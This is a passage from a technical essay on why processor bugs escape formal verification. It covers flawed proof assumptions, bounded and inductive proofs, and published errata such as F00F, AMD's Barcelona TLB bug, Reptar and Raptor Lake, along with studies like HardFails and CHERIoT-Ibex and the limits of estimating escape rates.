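If the receiver adds these numbers to a running total, the total is now 7 too high. The proofs in steps 1 and 2 are both correct. The receiver acknowledges within four cycles, as *R* requires, and the sender behaves properly in every case that *P* allows. But *P* is false in the joined system, which makes *Q* false too, because the request continues after the first acknowledgement. Because of this one false assumption, neither proof applies to the joined system. Step 3 would have failed immediately, with cycle 1 as the counterexample.

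Even if the designers correct the receiver so that it always waits one cycle, and all four steps succeed, the system can still fail because the protocol is wrong. Say the sender transmits a 16-bit counter over eight data wires, upper half first. If the counter moves from 255 to 256 between the two transfers, the receiver gets the upper half of 255, which is 0, and the lower half of 256, which is also 0, so it assembles the number 0. Each half arrived exactly once, and neither block broke a rule. The segment-fault bug on Intel's Core i7 was this kind of failure. To expose such a bug, an engineer has to write a property about the purpose of the exchange, for instance that the assembled number is one the counter recently held.

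### Assumptions that exclude too much

The assumption *P* was over-restrictive, meaning it excluded something the neighbouring block could really do. Engineers often end up with such assumptions when they remove false alarms. To keep a proof small, they may replace a neighbouring block with a black box whose outputs can take any value at any time. The tool then reports failures that the real block could never cause, and the engineer adds assumptions to rule them out. An assumption that excludes too much can also hide a real bug. Dessouky and colleagues warn that mistakes in this work can hide vulnerabilities, and that once a proof depends on such human choices, the tool no longer guarantees that the whole design is free of bugs.

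In the extreme case, the assumptions exclude every situation that the property is about, and the proof is vacuous. Suppose the receiver's engineer wants to prove

always (*r* ∧ *k* ⇒ the receiver stores *d*).

She means to assume that no request arrives while the receiver is busy, but mistakenly writes that no request arrives while it is free. The receiver acknowledges only when it is free, so the request signal *r* and the acknowledgement signal *k* are never on together. The tool therefore never examines a transfer, and the proof succeeds even if the receiver stores the wrong data.

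Engineers can catch this with a cover check, in which the tool searches for at least one run where *r* and *k* are both on. If no such run exists, something is wrong with the assumptions or the design. A cover check would not have exposed the mistake in *P*, though, because a receiver that is busy when a request arrives acknowledges it in a later cycle. The tool would have found an ordinary transfer of this kind, and the check would have passed.

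Engineers can also run the assumptions as automatic checks while simulating the whole chip, as Intel did on the Core i7. A check for *P* fails the first time the receiver acknowledges too early, which identifies the broken assumption. Unlike step 3, which covers every run, the check covers only the runs that engineers simulate. Neither method helps with the 16-bit counter, because every assumption there is true.

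### The F00F hang and the Barcelona erratum

Several well-known processor bugs arose from interactions between two parts that each worked in ordinary use. The published accounts don't establish whether engineers had formally verified any of these parts, so the bugs are evidence of how parts fail together, but not that a particular proof relied on a false assumption.

The Pentium's F00F bug, which became public in November 1997, let one invalid instruction freeze the whole machine. Programs can lock certain instructions so that nothing else can access memory between the instruction's read and its write. One of these instructions compares and exchanges eight bytes in memory. If a program names a register instead of a memory location, the processor should reject the instruction and start an error handler in the operating system. But when the invalid instruction was also locked, the processor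 used locked reads to look up the handler. The bus interface, which connects the processor to memory, then blocked all other accesses while waiting for matching locked writes that never came.

The bus interface relied on a locked write following every locked read. Valid instructions meet this condition, but this route into the error handler does not. Tests of invalid instructions could easily miss the bug if they left out the lock, and tests of locking could miss it if they used only valid instructions. Customers' programs were also unlikely to expose it, since Intel knew of no commercial software that contained the invalid instruction.

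According to Intel's published errata entry, the cause is that the handler may not start while the bus is locked. Operating-system vendors worked around the bug by rearranging the table that lists the handlers. One version made the lookup hit a missing page of memory first, and the extra accesses that followed released the bus. Intel later corrected the hardware in a new stepping.

AMD's Barcelona, a server processor launched in 2007, had a bug that involved its caches and its translation lookaside buffer (TLB). The TLB stores recent translations of programs' addresses into physical locations in memory. The full set of translations is in page tables, which are also in memory and can therefore be cached. When a program first reads or writes a page, the TLB has to set a bit in the page-table entry to record this. So the TLB sometimes changes data while the caches are moving it.

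A reader's comment at AnandTech (2008) quotes AMD's entry for the bug, erratum 298, which lists the possible effects as an error in the L3 cache's protocol, conflicting copies of a page-table entry, and data corruption. According to a Linux patch description reproduced at TechPowerUp, the bug can occur only when the TLB needs to set certain bits in such an entry. The symptoms suggest that the smaller L2 cache could pass an outdated copy of the entry to L3 while the TLB was still changing it.

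The repairs fit this explanation. According to AnandTech's *The "TLB Bug" Explained*, AMD's corrected stepping, B3, moves any modified page-table entry from L2 to L3, with very little loss of speed. The earlier workaround in the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, slowed memory access considerably because it added memory requests to every page-table access. The Linux patch instead set the bits in software, so the TLB never had to set them.

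AMD described the bug as highly random and said that normal desktop use would not trigger it. But it confirmed two cases to AnandTech, one with a standard set of benchmark programs on 64-bit Windows Vista and one with Windows XP running under the Xen hypervisor. AnandTech did not encounter the bug in its own tests but thought neither case was especially rare. According to The Tech Report, PC manufacturers knew of the erratum before launch. AMD first published an errata list for this processor family in September 2007 and did not add erratum 298 until the following February (AMD, 2008).

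### Reptar and a redundant prefix

In 2023, random testing exposed a similar conflict between an old rule about decoding instructions and a new way of copying memory. Intel and AMD processors let programs put prefixes in front of an instruction to change how it works, and usually ignore any that have no meaning for that instruction. Newer Intel processors have a fast method for copying short blocks of memory. On some of them, a meaningless prefix on a copy instruction that used this method could put the processor into an inconsistent state.

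Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers who analysed the bug, describes its effects in *Reptar*. The processor jumped to unexpected places, failed to take some jumps and recorded wrong instruction addresses. When several cores triggered the bug at once, the machine could report a hardware error and halt. An unprivileged program inside a virtual machine could cause this, which made the bug serious for cloud companies. Ormandy suspected that an attacker could also gain privileges, but did not know whether the corruption could be controlled well enough to do so.

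Google's test system generates random programs in two forms that should end in the same state, runs both and compares the results. This needs no model of the correct answer, so engineers don't have to predict which features might clash. However, it cannot detect a mistake that affects both forms equally.

Ormandy believes the bug arose because the part of the processor that decodes instructions miscalculated the length of the copy instruction. Later instructions would then have wrong addresses in the buffer that tracks them. He could not confirm this because outsiders cannot inspect the microcode or the processor's internal operations. Intel's advisory, *2023.4 IPU Out-of-Band (OOB)* (2023), credits seven Intel employees with finding the bug internally and Google's researchers with also reporting it. Intel repaired the affected processors with new microcode, and some newer products already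 had the fix when it published the advisory in November 2023. Intel therefore found the bug after products had shipped, but the advisory does not explain how earlier checks missed it.

### New return instructions in the Core Series 3

Two errata on Intel's 2026 list for the Core Series 3 are of the same type but much milder. Both involve FRED (Flexible Return and Event Delivery), a new mechanism for entering the operating system to handle an event and returning afterwards.

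Erratum WCL028 describes an interaction between FRED's new return instruction, ERETS, and branch tracing, an older debugging feature that records each jump a program makes. When ERETS returns to operating-system code, software can have the processor hold back interrupts until one more instruction has finished. If tracing is on and ERETS itself produces a trace record, the processor may fail to hold them back, and an interrupt may arrive one instruction too early. Intel has identified no workaround.

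Erratum WCL029 involves an interaction between FRED (Flexible Return and Event Delivery) and two older return instructions. When FRED is enabled and one of these instructions tries to return to less privileged code, the processor should raise a general-protection fault. It may raise a different exception instead, and it also marks the target segment's descriptor as accessed even though the return failed. Intel suggests that the operating system's exception handler clear this mark.

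Intel plans no fix for either erratum and doesn't give the root causes or say how it found them. Both were in the first edition of the list, so Intel knew of them by April 2026. WCL029 may occur because the older instructions still read and mark the descriptor before the new FRED rule stops them. For WCL028, the step that writes the trace record may clear the interrupt delay as a side effect.

These entries show why adding one feature can leave earlier checks of another incomplete. A proof that the old return instructions raise the right fault would have been complete before FRED existed, but it now covers only the case in which FRED is off, unless engineers extend it. Similarly, a proof that ERETS is correct would miss the faulty case if the model left out the tracing hardware.

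Testers can check every pair of features, but not every combination. Thirty features that can each be on or off have over a billion combined settings, but only 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. A test of the right pair can still miss the bug. To expose WCL028, the test must also request the interrupt delay and have an interrupt waiting exactly when ERETS finishes.

### A prefetcher that belonged to neither plan

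A check can also be missed when neither of two teams takes responsibility for it. *Performance Verification of the AmpereOne® CPU Core* (Al-Otoom, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ampere, which makes Arm-based server processors, checks that its cores are as fast as intended. This work relies on simulation and has no definite right answer, since nobody knows exactly how fast a new design should run a given program. Ampere therefore compares the RTL with a separate performance model on thousands of short program excerpts. It currently aims for the two to agree within 10 percent on at least 90 percent of the tests.

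Over four generations of cores, three performance bugs got past these checks and reached silicon. In one, a prefetcher sometimes stayed off after the core switched between its secure and non-secure states. Programs still computed the right results, but more slowly. The functional verification plan had no check that performance features still worked after such a switch, and the performance plan had no test that switched security states. Adding either one could have exposed the bug, but each team could reasonably have thought the case was the other's responsibility.

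The other two escapes had simpler causes. In the first generation, the table that predicts jump destinations sometimes mishandled high addresses. Operating-system code runs at these addresses, but Ampere's early tests were mainly user programs. In a later generation, Arm's memory tagging feature, which helps catch incorrect memory use, slowed the direct transfer of data from stores to loads. The test suite did not yet contain enough programs that used the new feature.

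Al-Otoom and colleagues conclude that such escapes often come from gaps in the tests rather than from flaws in the comparison method. The three cases support this, since the comparison could not reveal a slowdown that no test provoked. Close agreement between a model and the RTL is therefore only as informative as the tests behind it. Ampere eventually reached 99.9 percent agreement for the branch predictor, but that figure covers only situations that the test programs entered.

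One of Ampere's methods is well suited to finding interactions. Engineers run the same programs with a feature on and then off, and look for differences that should not exist. Stopping the clock in idle circuits, for example, should save power without affecting speed. When Ampere compared 500 program excerpts with and without this feature, some ran at different speeds. The engineers traced the difference to a circuit that chooses which data enters the cache next. Its choice should have depended only on which data was eligible, but it was also using a power-saving signal. Like Google's paired random programs, this comparison needs no independent description of the right answer. But somebody still has to think of switching the feature, and Al-Otoom and colleagues say that people can examine only a limited number of combinations. They propose that AI agents could run such comparisons across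 far more settings, but report no results.

### HardFails: 31 known bugs and what the tools missed

Researchers can also measure what verification misses by testing it on bugs they already know. Dessouky and colleagues, including engineers from Intel, did this in *HardFails* (2019), first released in 2018 as *When a Patch is Not Enough*. Their main test design was PULPissimo, an open-source chip with a simple processor core and many connected devices. They list 21 of the 31 bugs they examined as planted, many modelled on published vulnerabilities, and the other ten as already present in the design.

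The researchers looked for bugs in two ways. In a public competition, 54 teams searched mostly by reading the code and running simulations. The first phase lasted two months and used a simpler chip, and the final on PULPissimo lasted only eight hours. Separately, the researchers applied two JasperGold tools, one that checks ordinary properties and one that checks whether data can flow from a protected place to a forbidden one.

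Formal verification found 15 of the 31 bugs. According to the researchers' list, the teams found 19. Both found eight of the bugs, only formal verification found seven, only the teams found 11, and neither found five. However, the study's text credits one team with two of the seven bugs that the list attributes only to formal verification. The two approaches complemented each other. For instance, formal verification found a fault in an address decoder that every team had missed. If an error arrived while the decoder was still handling an earlier request, the decoder treated the next signal as valid regardless.

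The formal tools found 15 of the 31 bugs, but the researchers managed to write checkable properties for only 17, so the tools missed just two of the bugs they could check for. The main difficulty was therefore stating what the design should do, as Dessouky and colleagues conclude. The result is still too favourable, because the researchers used their knowledge of where each bug was to write the properties, and an engineer checking a new design would not have that knowledge.

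The study describes four kinds of flaw that the tools handled badly. The first spans many modules. Including all of them can exhaust the tool's memory, and leaving some out can hide the bug. The second is a difference in timing. In Ariane, another open-source processor, accessing a forbidden page took a different number of cycles from accessing a page that did not exist, so an attacker could learn which pages exist. The delay depended on at least seven modules, and the tools could not express timing properties directly.

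Third, the tools did not analyse the contents of caches. When Ariane returned from the operating system to an ordinary program, data fetched with higher privileges stayed in the cache, where the program could detect traces of it. The researchers found this flaw by reading the code. The fourth kind depends on software. In PULPissimo, they planted a bug that could leave an encryption key in unprotected memory. Whether the key is safe depends on an address that firmware chooses, so a proof about the RTL alone cannot show that it is. The firmware is in effect another neighbouring block, and an engineer who assumes that it chooses a safe address excludes the bug from the proof.

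Dessouky and colleagues call these limits fundamental, which is too strong for at least two of them. A cache is part of the RTL, so a tool can model its contents if it has the capacity. Engineers can also check timing by comparing two copies of a design that differ only in the secret data they hold. Both methods take a lot of resources, but that is a practical limit, not a fundamental one. The detection rates are also a poor guide to commercial practice, because the researchers chose the bugs and engineers at Intel or AMD know their own designs far better than outside researchers do.

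Later work has overcome some of these difficulties in particular designs, notably Bar Kama and Kaivola's leak check at Intel and the CHERIoT-Ibex proof by Ploix and colleagues. Neither project used the 31 bugs from HardFails, so we can't tell from their results how many of those bugs a current tool would catch. They also covered only an execution cluster and a small processor core, while the hardest HardFails bugs were in a complete chip with its connected devices and firmware.

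## Unfinished proofs and physical faults

A bug can escape formal verification even when every specification and assumption is right. It may be in logic that engineers had not formally verified before the design went to the factory, or it may come from a physical effect, such as a low supply voltage, that the verified model leaves out. Faster tools and more time would help with unfinished proofs, but not with physical effects, because RTL does not model voltages.

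### Why engineers ration proofs

A circuit with *n* bits of storage has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states, so the 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> states in the HardFails example correspond to about 67 bits, slightly more than two 32-bit registers hold. Formal tools can handle many states at once, which makes some circuits with thousands of bits easy to verify. But engineers often can't tell beforehand whether the tool's formulas will grow too large for its memory.

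If a full proof doesn't finish, engineers may settle for a bounded proof, which covers only a fixed number of clock cycles. The tool makes one copy of the circuit's logic for each cycle, connects the copies in sequence and searches for inputs that break the property in any of those cycles. Each extra cycle makes the search harder.

Engineers also run out of time. When designers change the signals between blocks, engineers have to revise their assumptions and properties. *Large-scale Application of Formal Verification* (Paruthi, 2010) named these constant changes as a drawback of proving individual blocks at IBM. A feature that arrives shortly before tape-out may get no finished proof. Two of the five bugs that Intel's proofs missed on the Core i7 were in logic whose proofs came too late.

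### A bug 65,536 steps deep

Suppose a memory controller numbers incoming requests with a 16-bit counter, which returns to 0 after 65,535. The controller must serve the oldest waiting request first, so it chooses the lowest number. This works until the counter wraps. If requests 65,535 and 0 are then both waiting, the controller serves request 0 first, although it arrived later.

If at most one request arrives per cycle, the counter wraps 65,536 steps from the starting state. A proof bounded at 100 cycles succeeds because the counter never gets past 100. To reach the bug, the tool would need more than 65,536 copies of the logic. For a 25,000-gate block, that is over 1.6 billion gates. With a 32-bit counter, the bug would be 4.3 billion steps away.

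Depth is a much smaller obstacle for other methods. A processor running at 2.66 GHz completes 65,536 cycles in about 25 microseconds. Even Intel's simulation of the full Core i7, at 2 to 3 cycles per second, would have taken only six to nine hours. A simulation can go deeper than a bounded proof because it follows one path instead of all of them, so it finds the bug only if two requests happen to be waiting when the counter wraps.

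A formal tool can find the bug too if engineers shrink the counter to four bits, so that it wraps after 16 steps, or start the search with the counter near its limit. They can also use induction, in which the tool checks single steps from any state that satisfies the property. In one such state, requests 65,535 and 0 are both waiting, so the tool finds the bug almost immediately.

The drawback of induction is false alarms. The tool may start from a state that can't occur in the real circuit, such as two waiting requests that both have the number 12, and report a failure. The engineer then has to prove an invariant, in this case that waiting requests always have different numbers. A variant called *k*-induction reduces false alarms by requiring the property to have held for *k* cycles in a row, which excludes some impossible starting states. But a complicated block can still need a great many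 invariants, as the Core i7's execution cluster did, so a team with a deadline may reasonably prefer a bounded proof to a complete one that would arrive after tape-out.

### A core that hangs after 1,044 days

AMD's erratum 1474 may be a real and far deeper bug of this kind. About 1,044 days after the last system reset, a core fails to wake from the CC6 sleep state and hangs, according to AMD (2023). The bug affects EPYC 7002 server processors (Tom's Hardware, *AMD's EPYC Rome Chips Crash After 1,044 Days of Uptime*).

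AMD doesn't give the cause, but it says that the time of failure varies with the frequency of the reference clock, which the chip uses to keep time. This suggests that a counter of clock ticks reaches its limit. The usual frequency of this clock is 100 MHz, at which a 53-bit counter would overflow after

2<sup>53</sup> / 10<sup>8</sup> seconds ≈ 1,042.5 days.

A clock running slightly slow would account for the difference. The match could still be a coincidence, since AMD doesn't mention such a counter.

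No normal test before sale runs for almost three years. AMD launched these processors in August 2019, so a machine bought at launch could not have run that long before June 2022. A bounded proof could not practically cover that much time either. If the cause is a counter, an inductive proof or a test that set the counter close to its limit could have found the bug, but someone would have had to suspect that elapsed time mattered. AMD plans no fix and advises customers to reboot in time or disable the sleep state.

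### Where IBM used formal tools on POWER7

IBM's largest use of formal verification up to 2010 was on POWER7, an eight-core server processor. IBM had first tried formal tools on the POWER3 in 1996. On the processors in between, a small team of specialists ran the proofs with little connection to the simulation teams. After analysing the bugs from these projects, IBM decided to use the tools much more widely. On POWER7, the teams that simulated each unit also planned its proofs, and many designers formally checked their own code before handing it over.

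IBM still had to choose where to apply the most effort. It selected blocks that were complex, that were hard to check by other methods, or whose predecessors had revealed bugs late in earlier projects. The larger the piece of the design, the narrower the questions that engineers tried to answer, as Paruthi describes:

| Part of the design | Use of formal methods |
|---|---|
| Block | Detailed proofs, for example about instruction fetching, queues and cache replacement |
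| Unit | Selected units, such as the floating-point calculations, which engineers compared with a reference model |
| Core, caches and memory | Selected questions about hangs, starvation and bus protocols, with irrelevant logic removed |
| Whole chip and multi-chip system | Mathematical analysis of simplified models, for example to rule out deadlock |

For the whole chip and the multi-chip system, the analysis covered a simplified model instead of the RTL, so it could miss mistakes made in turning the model into RTL.

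IBM engineers used equivalence checking to compare circuits before and after late changes that were not supposed to affect behaviour, such as those that save power. Near the end of the project, they compared small circuits first and worked up to the whole chip. When the check succeeded, what they had proved about the outputs of the old version also held for the new one. But a change that adds a function is meant to alter the outputs, so it needs new properties and new proofs.

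Formal verification found hundreds of bugs on POWER7, many of which Paruthi considered extremely difficult to find by traditional methods. Other bugs still reached silicon. A typical failure in the laboratory required many events to coincide, which is why simulation had missed it. IBM's engineers used formal tools extensively to recreate such failures in individual blocks and to prove that the repairs worked. A formal tool controls a block's inputs directly, so it can produce such a coincidence in a few cycles. A simulation of the whole chip would rarely reach it, because the surrounding logic influences what arrives at the block.

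The tools could therefore find these bugs once engineers knew where to look. Paruthi writes that the tools find the cause quickly when engineers understand the defect and have narrowed it down to an area of the logic. Before tape-out, engineers had no failing chip to learn this from.

Paruthi also writes that the proof environments built for blocks before tape-out were very useful for tracing silicon bugs. Some of the bugs were therefore probably in or near blocks that IBM had already examined formally, and escaped because of a missing property, a wrong assumption or a search that stopped too early. Paruthi doesn't report how many bugs reached silicon or how many the engineers failed to recreate, so it's impossible to tell from this account what share formal tools could have caught in time.

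### Two searches for known bugs at Intel

Two cases at Intel show different reasons why a proof may not have reached a bug. *Never too late with formal*, by Jain, Gupta and colleagues, describes using formal tools to reproduce bugs Intel had already seen on silicon.

One bug was in a bridge, a circuit that passes requests to read or write registers around a ring and returns the responses. Each message begins with a header, and some messages also contain data. When a request comes back from the ring, the bridge should discard it and forward only the response, which it recognizes by three fields in the header. But the bridge checked every word for these fields, including the data. If the value to be written matched the header of a response in those fields, the bridge sent out a fake response that corrupted register data. The fields total 24 bits, so a random data word matches about once in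 17 million.

The engineers wrote a property requiring the bridge to respond only after it has received a complete request. They built the proof environment from scratch for a block of about 25,000 gates and reproduced the bug in three person-days. A formal tool can cover every value of the data word, so it easily finds one that random tests hit once in 17 million tries. The block was small and the bug was only a few messages from the starting state, so the tools' capacity can't explain why no proof had found it, and apparently nobody had tried.

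The scheduler bug was much harder to reach. This circuit sends transactions through several pipelines, and under rare conditions it corrupted their data. One transaction had to be waiting for a retry when another arrived, with the pipelines aligned so that data from the new transaction overwrote stored data belonging to the waiting one. The engineers first tried a region of about 4 million gates, but the tool took too long to reach even ordinary events. They then chose a region of about 1.5 million gates and restricted the search further:

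- They fixed thousands of configuration bits at the values they had read from the failing chip.
- They allowed traffic on only two input channels.
- They skipped the long start-up sequence by copying a later state from a simulation.

With these restrictions, they reproduced the bug in four weeks, with about 300 person-hours of work.

Much of the information that made this search possible came from the failing chip. Before tape-out, nobody would have known which configuration to concentrate on. The restrictions suited the search for a known bug, but a proof under them would have been weak evidence that the scheduler was correct. Jain and colleagues later tried more configurations, removed the dependence on the copied state and checked more properties.

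Both searches also found failures that the engineers had not been looking for. The bridge environment produced five more scenarios that triggered the original bug, and later exposed a separate bug that every other method had missed. The scheduler environment produced three more failing scenarios. A fix that handles only the failure seen on the chip might leave the others in place. But people who recommend the method chose these successes. Jain and colleagues say that within a year they reproduced many silicon bugs before simulation could, but they do not say how many attempts failed.

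### A complete proof of a small core

Engineers can prove nearly all of a processor correct if it is small enough. Ploix and colleagues proved that the CHERIoT-Ibex core always makes the same sequence of memory reads and writes that its formal specification prescribes, if both start in the same state. They also proved that the core never gets stuck. These proofs hold for any number of cycles.

The core's simplicity made this possible. It has a three-stage pipeline and no branch predictor, virtual memory or cache of its own. Several errata described earlier depend on features it lacks. AMD's erratum 1499 requires a branch predictor, and the Barcelona bug requires caches and a TLB.

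Even so, the team had to find many invariants, mostly by hand, by studying the false alarms that *k*-induction produced. One concerned the core's pointers, which contain the limits of the memory they can access. The core stores these limits in compressed form, along with three precomputed bits that make them faster to unpack. If an inductive step begins with the wrong values in these bits, the tool reports failures that can't happen. The team therefore proved for each block that if all pointers entering it or stored in it have the right bits, so do all pointers that leave it or remain in it a cycle later. Together with a check of the starting state, these proofs establish the invariant for the whole core. Almost all of them finished instantly, and the slowest took about two minutes.

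Some of the alarms pointed to real bugs. When a program jumped outside its permitted range, the core changed the current address at once but raised no fault until memory responded. If an interrupt arrived in between, the core saved a pointer with the new address without checking that its limits were still valid. The limits could then move, which might give software access to memory it should not reach. The designers had left out the check because they believed an earlier stage ruled this case out.

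The roughly 30 bugs in CHERIoT-Ibex are not comparable to bugs that reach manufactured chips, because the design was still fairly immature and Ploix and colleagues expected that intensive simulation would have found some of them. Their results for the original Ibex core, on which CHERIoT-Ibex is based, are better evidence that proof finds bugs that tests miss. That core had already been through extensive functional verification, yet the same method found a bug in its memory protection.

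The proof still has gaps. The team did not attempt complete proofs of multiplication and division, and it excluded debug mode, memory-bus errors and some counters, largely because the specification didn't cover them. It also assumed that memory responds within ten cycles, although the memory protocol allows any delay. Larger processors are harder to verify. According to Ploix and colleagues, Arm's similar work on much more complex cores produced only bounded proofs and did not cover exceptions or the memory management unit.

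### What RTL leaves out

A proof about RTL treats every signal as a clean 0 or 1 that arrives on time. On the chip, a signal is a voltage, which takes time to change. Within one clock period *T*, the signal has to leave one storage element, pass through the logic and settle before the next element captures it:

*t*<sub>leave</sub> + *t*<sub>logic</sub> + *t*<sub>settle</sub> ≤ *T*.

At 4 GHz, *T* is 250 picoseconds. If the delays add up to 240 picoseconds, the circuit behaves as the RTL describes. If a lower voltage makes everything 10 percent slower, they add up to 264 picoseconds, and the next element may capture the old value. The RTL hasn't changed, so every proof about it still holds. Engineers check these delays with separate tools, for selected combinations of voltage, temperature and manufacturing variation. A formal proof relies on those checks just as it relies on assumptions about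 neighbouring blocks.

Five of the 37 errata on the Core Series 3 list concern electrical behaviour, power or bus timing. One of these is erratum WCL006. When the processor is colder than 5°C and one of its supply voltages is below 1.25 volts, the signals that wake it from a standby state may have the wrong timing, and the system may hang. Intel has identified no workaround and plans no fix. Proving that the RTL always wakes up correctly would not help an engineer find this fault.

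Erratum WCL037 is the hang mentioned earlier, in which several cores wake together and their voltage rises too slowly. It occurs only while the ring connecting the cores is heavily loaded. Intel marks it as fixed and says the firmware that starts the machine may contain a workaround.

Engineers can represent part of such a fault in a formal model. For WCL006, they could let each wake signal arrive a few cycles early or late and try to prove that the system still wakes up. This would show how much timing variation the logic tolerates, but not how much occurs at 5°C. The same approach would help less with WCL037, because a core with too little voltage may compute almost anything. It would be more useful to prove that the power controller never wakes more than a certain number of cores at once, but engineers would need electrical analysis to choose that number.

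Both are design errata. Some chips may tolerate slightly lower temperatures or voltages than others, but replacing a chip with another of the same stepping would not remove the defect.

### Raptor Lake

In 2024, Intel traced instability in its 13th- and 14th-generation Core desktop processors (Raptor Lake) to both design mistakes and physical ageing. Hannaford's *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update* locates the problem in the clock tree, the network that distributes the clock signal within a core. One circuit in the clock tree is especially vulnerable to ageing at high voltage and temperature. As it ages, the clock signal may spend a different share of each period at 1, which can leave parts of the core too little time to finish their work. Intel calls this a shift in Vmin, the lowest voltage at which the processor runs reliably, and it means that a chip may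 later fail at the same voltage at which it passed its factory tests.

Intel identified four situations that could cause the damage:

- Some motherboards had power settings above Intel's guidance.
- Microcode allowed the fastest models to keep running at high performance when they were already hot.
- Microcode requested high voltages too often and for too long.
- Microcode and firmware requested elevated voltages even when the processor was idle or lightly loaded.

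Intel addressed the two faults through microcode alone in June and August 2024. A third update included both corrections and dealt with the voltage requests at light load. Intel's support page *Link to Summary Article for Gen 13/14 K-SKU Desktop Processors* attributed the elevated voltage to incorrect requests from a microcode algorithm.

Intel could in principle have proved that the requested voltage never exceeds a safe limit for the current temperature and load. But the safe limit depends on how quickly the clock circuit ages, and Intel presumably did not know of this weakness when it wrote the microcode. If the engineers had set the limit too high, the proof would have succeeded and the processors would still have aged.

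The Raptor Lake failures are hard to classify as either a design erratum or a defect in individual chips. The affected models shared a vulnerable circuit and faulty microcode, but each chip's condition depended on its settings, workload and age. New microcode can reduce further damage but cannot reverse existing damage. Intel told customers with unstable machines to contact the system manufacturer or Intel support.

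### One defective processor in a thousand

Some faults are specific to individual chips, so they never appear on errata lists. Meta, Google and Alibaba have reported that about one in 1,000 processors in their data centres causes silent data corruption, in which a program produces a wrong result with no error reported. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025) attributes such faults to ageing, variation between chips, and manufacturing defects that factory tests missed.

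Suppose on one chip, the wire that carries a 1 from the lowest bit of an adder to the next bit is stuck at 0. The chip computes 1 + 1 as 0, but still gets 2 + 1 right. It makes a mistake whenever both numbers are odd, which is a quarter of random pairs. The proof that the design adds correctly is still valid, but this chip no longer matches the design. Most users would soon notice a fault this frequent, but a real one may appear only at certain temperatures or under certain workloads.

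Chatzopoulos and colleagues consider arithmetic circuits the most likely source of silent corruption. A permanent fault in control logic usually gets noticed because it crashes the program. Caches commonly contain extra bits for detecting and correcting errors. Arithmetic circuits have little or no such protection because it would slow them down, so a wrong number can pass straight into a program's output. Silent corruption is therefore most likely in the part of the processor where proofs about the design are strongest and errata are rarest.

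The figure of one in 1,000 refers to defective processors, not wrong results. When *Veritas* appeared, no public data existed on how often programs in large data centres produced corrupted output. The figure implies about 100 defective processors in a data centre with 100,000. A design bug would be present in all 100,000 if they were of the same stepping.

Operators therefore need different tests for the two kinds of fault. Running the same calculation on two chips of the same model can expose a defective chip, because the results will differ. It can't expose a design bug like the one in the Pentium's division circuit, because both chips will give the same wrong answer. A proof about the design can rule out the division bug in every chip, but it can't detect a broken wire in a particular chip.

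A chip that passes its tests when new may also become defective later. Meta therefore keeps testing the machines in its data centres, both when they are out of service and while they run customers' workloads. Over six years, it tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors that silently corrupted data.

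## How far an escape rate can be calculated

The cases described so far show how bugs get past formal verification, but not how often. A simple measure is the escape fraction

*E* = *S* / (*P* + *S*),

where *P* is the number of bugs that engineers find before tape-out and *S* is the number that anyone finds afterwards. If engineers find 990 bugs before tape-out and 10 more turn up later, *E* is 1 percent. Bugs that nobody has found yet are in neither number, so *E* rises as people discover more bugs in a product.

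Published figures allow a very rough escape fraction for a whole processor, but not for formal verification.

### Two Intel processors

For the Pentium 4, *P* is 7,855. Intel's account of the project gives no value for *S*, and an errata list can't supply one because it leaves out the bugs that Intel repaired between tape-out and launch. Lists for other products, from 37 entries for the Core Series 3 to 129 for the Core 2 Duo, suggest that *S* could be around 100, but it could easily be several times higher or lower. This table shows the escape fraction for a range of assumed values:

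| Assumed *S* | Escape fraction |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25% |
| 50 | 0.63% |
| 100 | 1.3% |
| 200 | 2.5% |
| 500 | 6.0% |

Because *P* is so large, *E* is almost proportional to *S*. The precise count of 7,855 therefore does little to narrow the result.

The Pentium Pro, which Intel launched in 1995, allows a slightly better estimate. Intel recorded a 350 percent increase in bugs before tape-out from this processor to the Pentium 4. Taken literally, this means the Pentium Pro had about 1,750 bugs, or about 2,240 if Intel meant that the Pentium 4 had 3.5 times as many. Gwennap wrote in the newsletter *Microprocessor Report* that Intel's errata list for the 150 MHz version contained 30 problems within days of the launch. Using 30 for *S* gives an escape fraction of 1.3 to 1.7 percent. This is probably too low, since customers had barely started using the processor. The bug in its conversion instruction,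 for example, became known only in 1997.

The result also depends on what engineers count as a bug. On the Pentium 4, Intel filed a bug whenever a power-saving feature didn't work as planned, even if the processor still computed correctly. It did not count bugs in the test environments it had built for each cluster. Another company could count differently and get a different *P* for the same design.

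A low escape fraction doesn't necessarily mean a good product. Suppose one team finds 8,000 bugs before tape-out and misses 100, while a more careful team makes fewer mistakes, finds 2,000 and misses 50. The first team's escape fraction is 1.2 percent and the careful team's is 2.4 percent, even though the careful team's customers get half as many bugs.

### What a rate for formal verification would need

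The same formula could measure formal verification alone. If proofs find *F* bugs in a block and miss *M*, the miss rate is *M* / (*F* + *M*). For the execution cluster of the Core i7, *M* is at least 5, but Kaivola and colleagues didn't publish *F*. If *M* is 5, the miss rate would be 9 percent if the proofs had found 50 bugs and 1 percent if they had found 500.

Errata lists are even less help, because they don't show which blocks engineers had proved correct. Without this information, a bug in a USB controller would count as a failure of formal verification even if nobody had tried to prove the controller correct.

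Calculating an escape rate would also require knowing which properties were proved. If engineers proved only that an arbiter never gives two grants at once, and the arbiter later hangs, the hang does not contradict the proof. On the Core i7, five bugs got past the programme as a whole, three of them because of mistakes in the formal specification, and none because the tool had proved a false statement. So *M* could be 5, 3 or 0, depending on whether it counts failures of the programme, the specifications or the tool.

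The hardest number to obtain is how many bugs would have escaped without the proofs. For the Pentium 4, Intel's engineers estimated about 20, at most about a fifth of the bugs their proofs found. This is only their judgement, since Intel didn't also validate the same blocks without proofs. Post-silicon tests might also have caught some of the 20 before the processor went on sale.

### Three escapes among 2,700 microinstructions

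Dividing the three silicon escapes in the Core i7's execution cluster by its 2,700 microinstructions gives 0.11 percent, but this is not a failure rate per proof.

One microinstruction could need several proofs, so the number of microinstructions is not the number of proofs. Also, one of the three escapes was not a failure of a proof, because it was in logic that nobody had yet proved.

Most of the 2,700 microinstructions may have been correct from the start, and proofs of correct microinstructions don't show how good the method is at catching bugs. If only 100 had contained a bug and the proofs had missed three of those, the miss rate would have been 3 percent, 27 times the rate calculated over all 2,700.

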